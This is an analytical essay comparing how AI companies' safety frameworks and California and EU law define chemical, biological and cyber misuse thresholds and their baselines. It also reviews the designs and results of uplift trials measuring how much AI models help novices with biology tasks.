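AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe the capabilities at which a model would need stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), an overview by the AI safety non-profit METR, lists twelve companies that have one. A threshold for chemical, biological or cyber misuse can have the same five parts as a standard of ordinary skill: an attacker, the attacker's goal, the tools available without the model, the date of those tools, and a margin. Companies often leave out one or more of these parts, and the same model can cross one company's threshold but not another's.

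### OpenAI's biological threshold, clause by clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI then requires strong safeguards against misuse before it releases the model.

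The threshold covers help to a novice, whom OpenAI defines as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, in creating a known threat. Novel threats come under Critical. The baseline is "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", the year before ChatGPT appeared. An evaluator therefore has to judge what the model would add for a novice who already has every textbook, database and search engine of 2021.

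OpenAI compares a model's help to novices with what they could do using 2021 tools, but it doesn't say whether it means novices of 2021 or novices of today. If people who learn with AI lose some unaided skill, as the school mathematics trial by Bastani and colleagues suggests they can, a novice of 2026 with only 2021 tools would do worse than a novice of 2021, and the model would seem to add more. If AI tutors have instead taught novices more biology, the model would seem to add less.

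The margin requires help that is meaningful and that also enables the novice to create the threat. The second requirement is harder to meet, because a model could take novices from a tenth of the way to two-thirds of the way, which is a great deal of help, without enabling them to make a weapon.

OpenAI states no baseline for the Critical threshold. A model reaches it by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or by completing the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention once someone connects it to the right equipment. The first criterion needs a baseline because what an expert could already do without the model depends on the expert's other tools. The second doesn't, since it depends only on what the model can do.

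### The "net new" test

OpenAI also uses a baseline to decide which kinds of risk should have a threshold. One of its five criteria is that the risk must be "net new", meaning that an attacker could not currently cause the harm, at that scale or cost, using existing tools without frontier AI (the most advanced models). Here OpenAI gives 2021 only as an example date for those tools.

Excluding frontier AI from the existing tools is essential. If chatbots became good enough to help novices make a known weapon, and those chatbots counted as existing tools, the risk would no longer count as new, and OpenAI could stop tracking it just as it became real.

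OpenAI based its criteria partly on Meta's. The test in the current version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, excludes all "general-purpose AI" and gives no year. This exclusion is clearer than OpenAI's, since a model at the frontier in 2024 may no longer be there in 2026.

### One tier with a date and one without

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older framework is still the foundation of its approach. The new document sorts models into three tiers for most of the risks it covers. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, Tier 2 repeats the High threshold, including the 2021 date. Tier 1 has no date, and a model belongs in it if it offers "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search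 engines", or slightly helps experts.

Search engines now write answers with AI, so a model can fit the descriptions of both Tier 1 and Tier 2. Suppose a model helps a novice far more than anything available in 2021, but only about as much as the AI answers in an ordinary 2026 search engine. Its minimal advantage over search engines puts it in Tier 1, but its large advantage over 2021 tools could put it in Tier 2. OpenAI would presumably choose the higher tier, since it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out. But a less cautious company could use the same wording to justify the lower one.

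Tier 2, too, is only partly tied to 2021. OpenAI's example of Tier 2 help is information that a non-specialist would struggle to find "via open internet or manuals", and such information gets easier to find every year.

### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to have a dated baseline for novices too. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) compared what attackers could do with full access to the model and what they could do with "2023-level online resources". Anthropic assumed that the attackers had a basic background in science or engineering, funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise, whereas OpenAI's threshold specifies neither money nor time. Anthropic did not say whether online resources included the chatbots of 2023, such as GPT-4, which were much more useful than a search engine.

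Anthropic dropped this comparison when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.0 separates known weapons from novel ones and sets no baseline for either. The wording for known weapons is unchanged in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026. A model crosses that threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Without a baseline, an evaluator has to decide what to compare that help with.

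The omission may make little practical difference for now, because Anthropic plans to maintain or improve the protections it already applies against this threat. It would matter if the company ever wanted to relax them. Without a stated baseline, Anthropic could argue that a model had stopped being a significant help just because similar help had become common, an argument that a 2023 baseline would rule out.

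In May 2026, Anthropic restored a baseline to its threshold for novel weapons. A model now crosses the threshold if it can replace the scarce human expertise that is "currently the primary barrier" to developing them. Such a model would let a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhD graduates do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise". Anthropic also lowered the minimum potential damage that counts, from far beyond that of COVID-19 to comparable with it.

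The footnote sets the baseline at 2023, which keeps the word "currently" from weakening the threshold as AI improves. Without it, once a few AI models could replace the specialists, a shortage of expertise would no longer be the main barrier, so the next model could not meet the threshold by removing it. Compared with 2023, that model still meets the threshold. This baseline is also higher than OpenAI's, because it includes some capable chatbots.

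### The main developers compared

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a world without generative AI as its baseline, in any year, while Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) uses currently available tools and information, including open-weight models. The table lists the main misuse thresholds, using Microsoft's general descriptions of the capabilities it tracks.

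| Threshold | Actor | Task | Baseline | Date | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biological and chemical | Novice with a basic technical background | Create a known threat | Unlimited access to existing tools | 2021 | "Meaningful" help that enables success |
| OpenAI, Critical, biological and chemical | Expert, or the model alone | Develop a novel threat, or complete the full cycle for a regulated or novel one | None stated | None | Enables the expert, or needs no human |
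| OpenAI, High, cyber | None stated | Scale up attacks, or find and exploit useful flaws | "Existing bottlenecks" | None | Removes the bottlenecks |
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Make or obtain, and deploy, a weapon | None stated | None | "Significantly help" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Well-resourced team | Design and deploy a weapon | Best AI models of the time | 2023, as an example | Replaces a world-leading specialist |
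| Google DeepMind, CBRN | Actors with low to medium resources | Reference scenarios | No generative AI | None | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | None stated | High-impact attacks | No generative AI | None | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Meta, known medium-impact weapons | Small cells with low or moderate skill | Complex laboratory work, or a more damaging attack | No general-purpose AI, under the "net new" test | None | "Substantially contribute" |
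| Meta, cyber intrusion | None stated | Break into a typically defended environment | No frontier AI | None | Significantly less cost or time |
| Microsoft, CBRN and cyber | Anyone seeking to attack | Weapon, or highly disruptive cyberattack | Available tools, including open-weight models | Time of assessment | "Significant" uplift |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reported an emerging consensus on a core biosafety threshold among the forum's member AI companies. Their published thresholds still describe the attacker differently. OpenAI and Anthropic describe novices by their training, whereas Google DeepMind describes attackers by their resources. A poor microbiologist fits Google DeepMind's description but is not a novice, while a millionaire with a physics degree may be a novice but not fit Google DeepMind's description. Since a model can help one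 of these people much more than the other, two careful evaluators could reach different verdicts on the same model.

Meta used a narrower test in version 1.1 of its framework, which was whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. No model does that if another would work as well. Now a model needs safeguards before release if it could "substantially contribute" to one. Meta still uses "uniquely enable" in part of its definition of critical risk.

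xAI (2026) relies on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. In its sections on weapons and cyberattacks it names no reference person and no set of tools for comparison, so a reader cannot tell how high a score would have to be or why.

### Cyber thresholds depend on the defenders too

Most of the cyber thresholds do not specify who the attacker is. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold if it removes "existing bottlenecks", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The word "existing" means the baseline changes over time, because a model cannot remove a bottleneck that is already gone. In its 2026 document, OpenAI added an attacker to the threshold, requiring substantial uplift to "small organizations".

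The Critical threshold has no baseline. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI repeated this definition in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), when it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached that level.

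Even so, this threshold can move, because "hardened" depends on what defenders do. If they use AI to find and fix flaws, a system that counted as hardened in 2025 may seem poorly defended in 2027, and a model will need more skill to meet the threshold. That seems right, since attacks that defenders have blocked are no longer dangerous.

Defenders have less chance of catching up with biological weapons than with cyberattacks. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities" if many more people could make such weapons. Google DeepMind likewise mentions the difficulty of building defences against some CBRN threats, but expects automated defence to help against cyberattacks. A baseline fixed at a particular date therefore makes more sense for biological weapons. For cyber misuse, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber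 Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends regular updates that account for how attackers use AI and how the balance between attackers and defenders has changed.

Meta uses human experts as a measure of difficulty. In one of its scenarios, a model finds and exploits flaws in popular software that would take expert teams at least a month, on average, to find. If the experts can use AI, a flaw that once took them a month might take a day, and only much harder flaws would still count. Meta also requires the model to be significantly cheaper or faster than anything feasible without frontier AI, which suggests that it means unaided experts, but it would be better to state this explicitly.

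### What California and the EU compare models with

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, including cases where a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. But it excludes the risk from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the kind of general model behind a chatbot).

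A developer therefore cannot use this exclusion merely because a rival's chatbot would give the same answer. But a journal article or a website would be enough, and the law does not say when it must have been published. If someone posts a chatbot's answer on a public forum, a developer might argue that the forum is a separate source. The legislature probably did not intend that, but as people publish more AI-written text, a court may have to decide whether such posts count.

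The exclusion also covers only information, not everything a model can do with it. A paper in a university library may be publicly accessible but useless to a novice. A model that explains the paper, answers questions and works out why an experiment failed gives help that isn't in the paper. How much the exclusion protects developers depends on how broadly courts read "substantially similar".

The EU's AI Act compares general-purpose models with each other, not with human ability. It places extra duties on those with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. That standard rises whenever a better model appears, so a new model in 2026 could be more dangerous than anything available in 2024 and still fall short of it.

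The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Even if the European Commission leaves this figure unchanged, the range of models it captures will shift. More models exceed it as companies train larger ones, but more efficient training also lets developers produce the same capabilities with less computing power. Anthropic's 2025 policy estimated the gain in efficiency at about 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train in 2024 would take about 1.3 × 10²⁴ in 2026, well below the threshold. Anthropic (2026) also proposes 10²⁵ operations as a threshold for legislation, but acknowledges this problem and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

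### Which baselines move by themselves

If nobody amends these texts, OpenAI's 2021 baseline for novices and the legal compute figures stay the same. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, Microsoft's baseline and OpenAI's Tier 1 still change as new models and tools come out. California's exclusion grows as people publish more. Google DeepMind's baseline changes more slowly, because it leaves out generative AI but not other new tools or research.

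Suppose novices can complete 10% of a test exercise with the tools of 2021, 25% with the best AI models of 2023, 60% with today's open-weight models, and 65% with a new model. The new model improves on the 2021 tools by 55 percentage points, on the 2023 models by 40, and on today's open-weight models by only 5. An evaluator using OpenAI's baseline for novices would be alarmed, while one using Microsoft's might see little reason for concern.

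### The case for a dated baseline

A baseline fixed at a past date shows the total change, even if each new model adds little to the last. Anthropic gave this reason in its 2025 policy, saying it wanted to measure risk relative to the world of 2023 to understand how much risk current models were creating. A fixed baseline also prevents a company from escaping a threshold by waiting for everyone else's tools to improve.

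Evaluators cannot recreate the conditions of 2021, because today's search results include AI answers and most volunteers for an experiment have probably used a chatbot. Anthropic admitted in the same policy that its comparison was "hard to make in practice", even though it was then looking back only two years. By 2030 an evaluator using OpenAI's baseline would have to imagine a novice without nearly a decade of new tools.

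Patent judges do something similar when they decide what a skilled person knew on a filing date many years earlier. But they can rely on dated publications, and they only have to decide whether an invention was obvious. An evaluator has to estimate how often novices would have succeeded, which few people recorded at the time.

With an old baseline, an evaluator can also mistake the effects of other changes for the effects of AI. If laboratory equipment has become cheaper and easier to use since 2021, novices in 2026 will do better even without a chatbot. An evaluator who compared people who have a new model and new equipment with people who have neither would attribute the whole improvement to the model. To avoid this, the evaluator would have to give both groups the same equipment, but then the baseline would no longer truly represent 2021.

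A baseline fixed at a past date may also eventually stop distinguishing between models. In the example, freely available models already add 50 points to what novices could do in 2021. If that increase is enough to count as dangerous, nearly every new model will cross the threshold. That classification may be correct, but it won't help a company decide which of its models most needs protection, or estimate how much safer the public would be if it restricted one of them.

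Both baselines are needed because they serve different decisions. A dated baseline is better for deciding how much protection the public needs from AI-assisted attacks as a whole, and a moving one is better for estimating what one company's safeguards can contribute. Google DeepMind already partly uses both, since it sets its thresholds against a world without generative AI but can consider other public models when it judges the remaining risk. Companies could make dated comparisons easier by keeping detailed results from people working with today's tools for evaluators to use in 2030.

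### "Meaningful" has no number

Whichever baseline a company chooses, it has to say how large a difference matters. The thresholds use words such as "meaningful", "significant" and "substantial", and critics object that these have no number attached. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The companies partly accept this criticism. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis, and in 2025 Anthropic said it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold for CBRN weapons.

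The frameworks do contain numbers, but for things other than how much a model helps someone. OpenAI's 2025 framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Under Meta's framework, a model stays at moderate risk or lower if its chance of solving simple hacking challenges within ten attempts is below 75% in every category. If attempts are independent and the challenges equally hard, a model would reach 75% with about a 13% chance of success on each attempt. This is a cautious cut-off for deciding when to run harder tests, but it measures what the model can do alone.

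Choosing a number for uplift is hard because the same change can be large in relative terms and small in absolute terms. Suppose 2 in 1,000 novices would succeed in making a weapon with the tools of 2021, and 6 in 1,000 with the model. The model triples their chance of success but raises it by only 0.4 percentage points. If 500 people tried, the expected number of successes would rise from one to three. That increase is plainly meaningful if each success could kill thousands of people, and much less so if each would cause a minor injury.

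The margin should therefore depend on the size of the harm as well as the change in probability, much as in the Hand formula for negligence. Google DeepMind's "additional expected harm" comes closest to this, though the company doesn't give a number for "severe scale" in its thresholds.

Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds as more flexible than fixed numbers while the science is immature. A precise limit on a poor test could also give false confidence. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* scores the companies against 65 criteria adapted partly from nuclear power, aviation and finance. Those industries can estimate probabilities from long records of failures, but nobody has comparable data on novices who tried to make a biological weapon with AI.

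Secrecy is a weaker excuse. Anthropic said in 2025 that it kept a list of specific capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards. It treated the list as sensitive, but planned to share it with organisations such as AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. A company is sensible not to publish a list of the most useful steps towards a weapon, but it could say, without helping an attacker, that it would treat a doubling of novices' success rate as meaningful. Saying so before testing the model would also make it harder for the company to explain away an inconvenient result.

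## Uplift trials: how they work and what they found

A company that promises stronger safeguards once a model gives novices "meaningful" help needs a way to measure that help. The most direct way is an uplift trial. Researchers give some novices an AI model and others only the internet, then compare how well they do at the same task. The largest laboratory trial so far found little benefit from the models of mid-2025, but a study of computer-based tasks found a large benefit from almost the same models.

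### How a trial works

Researchers start by deciding who counts as a novice. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) limited their biology participants to people who had completed at least one relevant college course but not a degree in the subject. If such limits are too loose, a trial may recruit people whom no assistant could help in the time available, or people who hardly need one.

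The researchers then assign participants to groups at random. If volunteers chose their own group, the more confident ones might prefer the AI group and do better because of their confidence rather than the AI. Random assignment evens out such differences in large groups, but two groups of ten can still differ a good deal by chance.

The control group can usually use the internet, and the AI group can use the internet plus one or more models. Researchers have to keep the control group from using AI, including the AI summaries now in search results, and this gets harder every year. They also have to decide whether to leave the models' usual safeguards on. With the safeguards off, a trial measures what a model could contribute if someone bypassed them.

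Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they assign harmless tasks that require similar skills, or ask for written plans that nobody carries out. Scorers should not know which group produced the results. The researchers should also register their main outcome in advance, because with five tasks and several measures of each, at least one result is likely to look impressive by chance.

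Researchers then estimate the uplift and a 95% interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data. "No significant difference" means that the interval includes zero uplift, but in a small trial it may also include a large uplift.

### Differences, ratios and odds ratios

If p₀ is the control group's success rate and p₁ is the AI group's, researchers can express uplift in two simple ways:

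- as a difference, p₁ − p₀
- as a ratio, p₁ ÷ p₀

Suppose one model raises novices' success rate on a hard task from 1% to 3%, and another raises it on an easier task from 40% to 60%. The first model has the larger relative effect, because it triples the success rate while the second multiplies it by 1.5. But the second adds 20 percentage points rather than 2, which means 200 extra successes per 1,000 novices rather than 20.

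The difference is what counts for expected harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate expected harm as the number of attempts, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the harm from each success. If AI changes only the probability, the added harm is proportional to p₁ − p₀. (AI might also tempt more people to try, which a trial with recruited volunteers can't measure.)

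Success rates in a trial rarely match those of real attackers, because the stand-in tasks are usually easier than a whole attack. Suppose a model raises success on a stand-in task from 40% to 60%, but only one novice in 1,000 could carry out the real attack unaided. Adding the same 20 percentage points would imply that about a fifth of novices could do it with the model, which is hard to believe. Multiplying by the same ratio, 1.5, gives 1.5 in 1,000, which may also be wrong but is a more sensible first guess. Researchers should therefore publish the success rates with and without the model, so that readers can calculate either the difference or the ratio.

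Some researchers report an odds ratio instead. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and the odds ratio is the AI group's odds divided by the control group's. For the hard task it is 3.06, almost the same as the ratio of success rates. For the easier task it is 2.25, well above the ratio of success rates, which is 1.5. Anyone who mistakes an odds ratio for a ratio of success rates will overestimate the uplift, especially on easier tasks.

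### Early trials of attack planning

In the early trials, participants wrote plans. In a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, 15 teams planned a biological attack, either with or without the help of a language model released by summer 2023. Gupta and colleagues report that the plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 64% of the time). OpenAI tested GPT-4 the same year with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Average accuracy on a ten-point scale was 0.88 points higher with the model for experts and 0.25 points higher for students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

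Anthropic's 2025 planning trial of Claude Opus 4 had a larger result, which Gupta and colleagues list as an uplift of 2.53 times. This is a ratio of marks for written plans, so it doesn't mean that 2.53 times as many people would have succeeded. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note that the trial contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to the model, and that some earlier uplift studies had only eight to ten participants.

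### The eight-week laboratory trial

In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site put novices in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so many had some theoretical knowledge. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 people to the internet alone and 77 to the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety filters.

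Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless, and the researchers kept the tasks separate so that nobody assembled a complete workflow. Participants received goals but no instructions, and could try as often as they liked. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them. The main outcome, registered in advance, was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

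Four people in the AI group (5.2%) achieved this, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The table gives the results for each task. Several of its success rates are calculated from the published differences and ratios.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference in points (95% interval) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
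| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

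The difference in success with and without AI was largest for growing cells, but the ratio was largest for measuring RNA, where eight people succeeded with AI and five without.

The choice of measure also affects what the trial rules out. METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped run the trial, gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. An increase of that size is well outside the interval for the core tasks, but a doubling of the success rate is inside it. A company that had defined "meaningful" help as a doubling would still not know whether these models provided it.

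The intervals are wide because so few people succeeded. Active Site had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Several secondary results favour AI. The AI group finished growing cells about six days sooner on average, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the internet group. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the AI group grew cells successfully, compared with 62.5% of the internet group. That difference is statistically significant (p = 0.025), but the researchers tested only for a benefit from AI and did not correct for testing several tasks.

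After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues also combined the tasks in one statistical model. The estimated ratio for a typical task of this kind was 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of at least some benefit. They conclude that the AI models of mid-2025 did not substantially increase novices' completion of complex laboratory work, but probably gave a modest benefit. They also warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate of the risk.

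Even a much larger uplift would not raise risk in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is only a judgement, but it fits the fact that laboratory skill is one of several things an attacker needs.

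### Novices on computer-based tasks

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices biology problems from eight benchmarks that they could solve at a desk, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered questions over two months, switching between the internet alone and the internet plus AI. The researchers randomly assigned the other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, to work with or without AI, usually on one longer task.

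AI raised novices' overall accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a gain of about 12 percentage points and a ratio of roughly 3.5. The headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio (interval 2.63 to 6.87) rather than a ratio of accuracies. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the figure without identifying it as an odds ratio. The uplift is large on any of these measures.

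On a virology test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it, and experts scored 31.0%. These scores look low partly because participants had to select every correct statement and no incorrect one. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. On the fourth, about molecular biology, they scored 25.3% and the experts 32.5%.

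This doesn't make the novices experts, since the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI, and could presumably have used the models better than the novices did. The novices also didn't get the most out of the models. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, nearly twice the novices' score with AI.

AI didn't help on one long virology task, where the control group averaged 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%. The researchers had given everyone the paper describing the method, so participants had to interpret it but not find it. If that explains the result, AI may help on other tasks largely by finding the right information. But the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this task is weak evidence either way.

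Only ten people answered the questions on six of the eight benchmarks, and they alternated between conditions in a fixed, non-random order. A few participants found questions from two public benchmarks posted in full online. These problems seem unlikely to explain the whole gain, but the result may not generalise to novices as well as the large number of questions suggests.

### Why the results differ

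The most obvious explanation is that a laboratory task requires participants to produce a living culture or a usable sample, rather than just the answer that a desk task requires. Someone can read correct instructions and still contaminate the cells. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show people what to do with their hands.

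But lack of manual skill can't explain all the results, because DNA assembly, the one task on which the AI group did worse, depends heavily on analysing sequences and choosing materials, which people do at a desk. The models often gave wrong answers. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they were no quicker to request the correct ones. A model with a high benchmark score can therefore still make mistakes that a novice won't notice until an experiment fails.

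Newer models don't explain the gap either. Both studies used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and the laboratory group also received GPT-5 partway through. The age of the models matters more when applying the results to late 2026. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports scores of 48.3% to 61% for 13 open-weight models on the July 2026 version of the pathogen test. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested alone averaged 41.1%. Neither study shows how much these higher-scoring models would help a novice in a laboratory.

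The laboratory trial allowed far more time, up to 156 hours per person. Half of the AI group had succeeded at growing cells by day 31, and half of the internet group by day 45. Part of AI's benefit was speed, so its effect on the success rate depends partly on the deadline. A longer trial might also have let more people finish the harder tasks and given a clearer answer about the whole sequence.

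In both studies, novices struggled to make full use of the models. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their work. METR points out that a trial measures the model together with the participants' skill at using it, so it may understate what more practised users could do. But people in the laboratory trial who used AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so more practice at prompting may not have been enough.

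The two results can both be correct, each for a different part of an attack. Suppose a novice has a 10% chance of producing a sound plan and then a 5% chance of carrying it out, or 0.5% overall. If AI triples the first chance to 30% and doesn't change the second, the overall chance also triples, to 1.5%, but it rises by only one percentage point. A large uplift in planning therefore adds few successes while the laboratory work remains this hard, but it would add many more if something else made that work easier.

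### Trials since mid-2026

Two later trials again used written plans. In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the risk consultancy Nemesys Insights, reported a study of 527 non-experts and a model that Amazon had not yet released. Some planned without the model, some with it from the start, and others without it on the first day before revising their plans with it on the second. Experts graded the plans in four domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) without knowing which had involved AI.

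The researchers called an improvement material only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least 10% of the scoring scale, both for new plans and for revisions. Only the radiological domain met this standard. Biology did not, although experts rated the model's instruction as at least expert-level in 19% of the biology cases they assessed. After Amazon added safeguards, the radiological result fell below the threshold on a retest.

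This rule specifies a number, unlike words such as "meaningful" and "significant". But on a scale from 0% to 100%, a rise from 1% to 3% can never satisfy it, even if the researchers are certain of the rise and a success would be terrible. The test of revisions has a different weakness. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so an improvement on the second day could partly reflect the extra day's work. Requiring an improvement in new plans as well reduces that problem.

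The November 2026 trial by Reflection AI, which develops open-weight models, was much smaller. Ten novices had five hours to write a laboratory plan using its model Beam, and ten others did the same with Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model. The Beam users scored 0.4 on average and the Kimi users 6.6. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero, and one Kimi user's score of 56 made up about 85% of that group's total.

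Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The low average scores offer some support, since people without AI could hardly have scored below zero, which limits how much the models could have added on average. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much either model added, and an average hides the one person who did far better than the rest. Ten people are also too few to rule out rare successes. Even if nobody in a group of ten succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level.

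METR thinks large laboratory trials are rare mainly because few people have the skills to run them, and considers cost a smaller obstacle. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as a leading biology benchmark, but it took the full attention of a team of four for more than a year. Such trials are also too slow for release schedules. Companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running. METR therefore proposes running trials about every six months, separately from releases, to check whether the quicker tests used at each release are still reliable. This works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, which it can't do for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

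## Control groups when everyone already uses AI

A trial repeated every six months needs a new control group each time, and people who work without AI are getting harder to find. Patients in a drug trial who don't receive the drug usually can't get it elsewhere, whereas participants in an AI trial can open a chatbot on their phones. A researcher made this comparison in an interview for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the experience of 16 people who have run uplift studies.

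### How AI gets into the control group

Control participants can get help from AI without breaking any rules. They may see AI answers in search results, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, points out that they may also read AI-written text on websites. In a trial that lasts weeks, they may also ask a chatbot for help in the evening or pick up tips from friends in the AI group.

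Cruces and colleagues looked for rule-breakers in their office experiment by recording when participants left the page and saving their replies every minute. In the control group, 31% left the page during the task. The researchers found direct traces of AI, such as pasted pieces of a chat, in 6% of the group, and suspicious jumps in word count in another 7%. These methods would miss someone who read an answer on a phone and typed it in, and could wrongly flag someone who drafted a reply elsewhere.

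Hong and colleagues had much more control over participants in their laboratory trial, where they supplied the laptops, blocked chatbots and AI search summaries, and banned homework. Only four of the 76 people in the internet group later admitted to using AI, in at most a quarter of their sessions, and excluding them didn't change any conclusions.

Blocking access to AI during a trial cannot remove what participants have already learned from it. According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), most participants in such trials will probably be college students who already know AI systems. Even if they follow every rule, they may not perform as students would have in 2021.

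### Programmers who won't work without AI

METR (2026) found that some people no longer want to be in a control group. In its first trial, in early 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR began a second trial that August to see whether newer tools had changed this. Programmers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The data cover more than 800 tasks by 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

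The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the time saved. More programmers than before were unwilling to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without it. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

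Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would save one hour on each of six tasks and eight hours on each of the other four. If she submits only the first six to a trial, the measured saving is 10%, but AI would save 38% of the time across all ten. The trial's estimate is too low, even though its control condition is free of AI, because the tasks that benefit most are missing.

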